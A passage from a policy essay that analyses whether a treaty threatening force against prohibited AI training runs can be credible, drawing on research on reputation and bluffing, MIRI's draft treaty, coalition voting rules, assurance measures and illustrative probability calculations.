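Political scientists disagree about that cost. Daryl Press of Dartmouth College, who wrote *Calculating Credibility*, thinks leaders in a crisis judge an opponent by its power and interests. He wrote that if a country has the means and the motive to carry out a threat, others will believe it "even if the country has bluffed in the past" (quoted in Dartmouth Now's *Quoted*, 2014). From 1958 to 1962 the Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and backed down, but Press found that this did not destroy its credibility with American and British leaders.

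The usual counterexample is Hitler's remark in 1939 that his enemies were "worms" whom he had seen at Munich, where Britain and France had given way the year before. Press's answer, according to The National Interest's *American 'Credibility'*, is that Hitler and his generals reasoned largely from the military balance. The American Conservative also quotes Press's observation that leaders ignore their enemies' past conduct when judging threats, but assume that their enemies are studying theirs.

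Another political scientist, Jonathan Mercer, offers a psychological explanation. People tend to attribute an adversary's unwelcome behaviour to its character and its welcome behaviour to circumstances, so when a rival backs down, they do not conclude that it is weak. On this theory, a state can earn a reputation among its enemies for toughness but not for weakness.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied, in an academic article and in War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?*, that the sceptics had looked for reputation in the wrong place. By the time a crisis begins, leaders have already absorbed an opponent's record into their view of what it cares about, so they have little reason to mention it. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned from British conduct over Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not fight. A historian who studied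 only the weeks after the invasion would miss this. (The foreign minister was also wrong, so reputation can matter and still mislead.)

In a study of disputes since 1816, a state that had yielded without fighting in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. After yielding over territory, it was more than 15 times as likely to face another territorial challenge.

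Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain objected in *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016) that these figures record who won or lost past disputes, not what anyone believed about the loser. She found that the United States carried out every compellent threat it made in a crisis between 1945 and 2007, yet most of those it made after the Cold War failed. In her account, Saddam believed in 2003 that the Americans would attack but doubted they would do what it took to overthrow him.

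Her evidence shows that a perfect record does not guarantee success, but it can't show that a bad record is harmless, because the United States didn't have one. A called bluff probably does some damage, mostly in similar disputes. This is a problem for an AI treaty, because its members would keep making the same threat about the same forbidden act. If one called bluff led targets to think that 5 per cent of enforcers were sincere, rather than 10 per cent, the tolerable rate of bluffing would fall from 33 to 16 per cent.

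Press's view does little to justify bluffing either. If governments suffer little when they are caught bluffing, more of them will bluff, which is how threats lost their value in the model.

### What a treaty changes

If a limit is published, the target knows what to avoid, which is the clarity Yudkowsky wants. Publishing it also makes a bluff easier to expose. Someone who makes a vague threat can excuse not acting by saying that the target never quite crossed the line. But if a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and inspectors confirm that one has taken place, everyone can see whether the members act.

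Inspections also help a state detect violations, which a threat alone cannot do. In MAIM, the threat of sabotage is meant to win inspections, but MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that this is circular, because a state that needs inspections to see a violation cannot use the threat effectively without them. The essay suggests drawing the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. Treaty members would accept inspections at the start, long before any dispute about force, but countries outside the treaty would remain hard to monitor.

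The rule for deciding on a strike may matter more than how sincere each member is. In a group of five, each member might have an independent 10 per cent chance of being willing to attack a violator. If any member may act alone, the chance that at least one will is 41 per cent, which is above the 25 per cent threshold. If three of the five must agree, the chance of an attack falls below 1 per cent, and if all five must agree, it is one in 100,000.

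Letting each member act alone makes the threat easier to believe, but it also makes it harder for the target to believe that it will be safe if it complies. Suppose that each member also has a 5 per cent chance of attacking a compliant state, through error or malice. The chance that at least one does so is 23 per cent, which raises the target's threshold to 42 per cent. This is just above the 41 per cent chance of being attacked for defying the treaty, so the target now defies it. These figures are only illustrative, because real members would influence one another.

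*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of MIRI's draft published by If Anyone Builds It, has a larger council of 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. A majority can order an inspection, whereas Scher and colleagues require consensus. Neither version requires a vote before a member uses force. Letting a majority order inspections and then requiring a vote before any use of force would protect compliant states better, but would make a strike much less likely.

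Members might well disagree about whether to strike when the time came. The violator could be one member's ally or trading partner, and intelligence agencies might interpret the evidence differently. The draft allows members to strike but does not require them to, so each could wait for another to take the risk. The clause could therefore become a bluff even if every government signed it sincerely.

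Automatic penalties would give a target less reason to suspect a bluff, because nobody would have to order an air raid. Scher and colleagues mention, but leave out of their draft treaty, switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's AI chips. Another option is chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Neither method would work on chips that had never been under the treaty's control, and a false alarm could shut down computers that were not violating the treaty.

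### Keeping a bluff secret

A bluff works only while the target doesn't know about it. A single leader can keep a private reluctance to strike secret for years, because it isn't written down. An agreed policy of bluffing would be harder to hide. Officials would have to know which war plans were for show, and legislators would ask, before ratifying the treaty, whether the government would really bomb another country. The minister answering them would have to either reveal the bluff or deceive the legislature, and the deception would make the consequences worse if the truth came out.

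A bluff is harder for a coalition to keep secret than for a single government, because more people might talk. If each of ten governments has a 5 per cent chance a year of revealing the bluff, the secret has about an 8 per cent chance of lasting five years. MIRI's proposed halt might have to last for decades. Members would also have to deceive each other, since a government that learned its partners were bluffing might leave and start its own AI project.

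A democracy can probably manage a short bluff by a few people during a crisis, but a permanent bluff written into a treaty looks close to impossible to keep up.

### Relying more on assurance

A government can also try to make others less afraid of what it will do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they do not attack first out of fear.

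They identify two main obstacles. The first is a form of the commitment problem, in which penalties that look large now may seem trivial once AI has made the United States far stronger. The second is that the country's intentions may change, either because new people take office or because the chance to dominate tempts current leaders.

Spending money now does little to show that a government will keep a promise not to dominate others, because a government that planned to break the promise later would gladly spend the money to avoid being attacked in the meantime. It is more effective to attach a penalty to breaking the promise. In the simplest model, if an aggressive government would gain V by dominating a rival and lose m by breaking its promise, the promise is safe to rely on only when m is at least V. Damage to the government's reputation alone would probably not be a large enough penalty.

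For the near term, Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures:

- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specs, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave.
- Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, and could close gaps in the rules for reporting covert operations.
- The Pentagon could stop using the secrecy status that hides some weapons programmes from most of the responsible committees when those weapons come from AI.
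- Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint.

They also discuss ideas they think are politically very unlikely today. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked someone. It could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack. Or it could arrange for important military computers to shut down automatically after an American first strike. The last idea resembles the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran. A way to cancel the shutdown might let a powerful state escape the penalty, but without one nobody could correct a false alarm.

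These measures can prevent a war without removing all doubt. In the model, a rival loses c by fighting now and a larger amount, V_B, if it waits and the United States dominates it. If it only compares expected losses, it attacks when it thinks the chance of domination exceeds c/V_B. If c is 30 and V_B is 100, that threshold is 30 per cent, so reducing the rival's estimate from 40 to 25 per cent would prevent the war.

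A believable promise of restraint could also help a treaty on AI. Fear of domination is one reason to build superintelligence, so the promise might lower G, the value of the project to the target. If G fell from 10 to 5, the chance of a strike needed to make the target comply would fall from 25 to 14 per cent. The target would then comply even if two thirds of the insincere enforcers bluffed.

But some of the proposals weaken an enforcement threat. If Congress has more say over first strikes, other countries have less to fear from the president, including any country with a forbidden data centre. Restraint also does nothing to prevent accidents, so an American promise not to conquer anyone does not reassure people who think that nobody will be able to control the AI.

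### What the disagreement depends on

Much of the dispute depends on how grave people think the danger is. Suppose that a catastrophe caused by AI would be ten times as bad as the war that a strike might start, and that the chance of such a war is 5 per cent. A strike is then worth the risk if the project has more than a 0.5 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe. A government that thinks extinction is the likely result can make the threat sincerely, but one that puts the chance at one in 10,000 could only be bluffing and would do better not to threaten force. A coalition containing both kinds of government will have trouble convincing anyone that it is united.

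How often a sincere threat would lead to strikes on the wrong target depends on how well members can detect violations. If one suspected site in 50 breaks the limit, and intelligence flags 90 per cent of the violators and 5 per cent of the innocent sites, only 27 per cent of the flagged sites are guilty. A coalition that always carried out its threat would therefore mostly bomb innocent data centres. If inspections cut false alarms to one in 1,000 innocent sites, 95 per cent of the flagged sites would be guilty. Without inspections that good, critics who oppose a force clause have a much stronger case than its supporters.

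Whether a strike is justified also depends on how likely it is to escalate. In the example above, raising the chance of war from 5 to 50 per cent raises the danger needed to justify a strike from 0.5 to 5 per cent. Yudkowsky would still strike, but many governments that had signed the treaty in good faith would not. A nuclear-armed violator would know this, so a threat against it would be the hardest to make believable and the most dangerous to make as a bluff.
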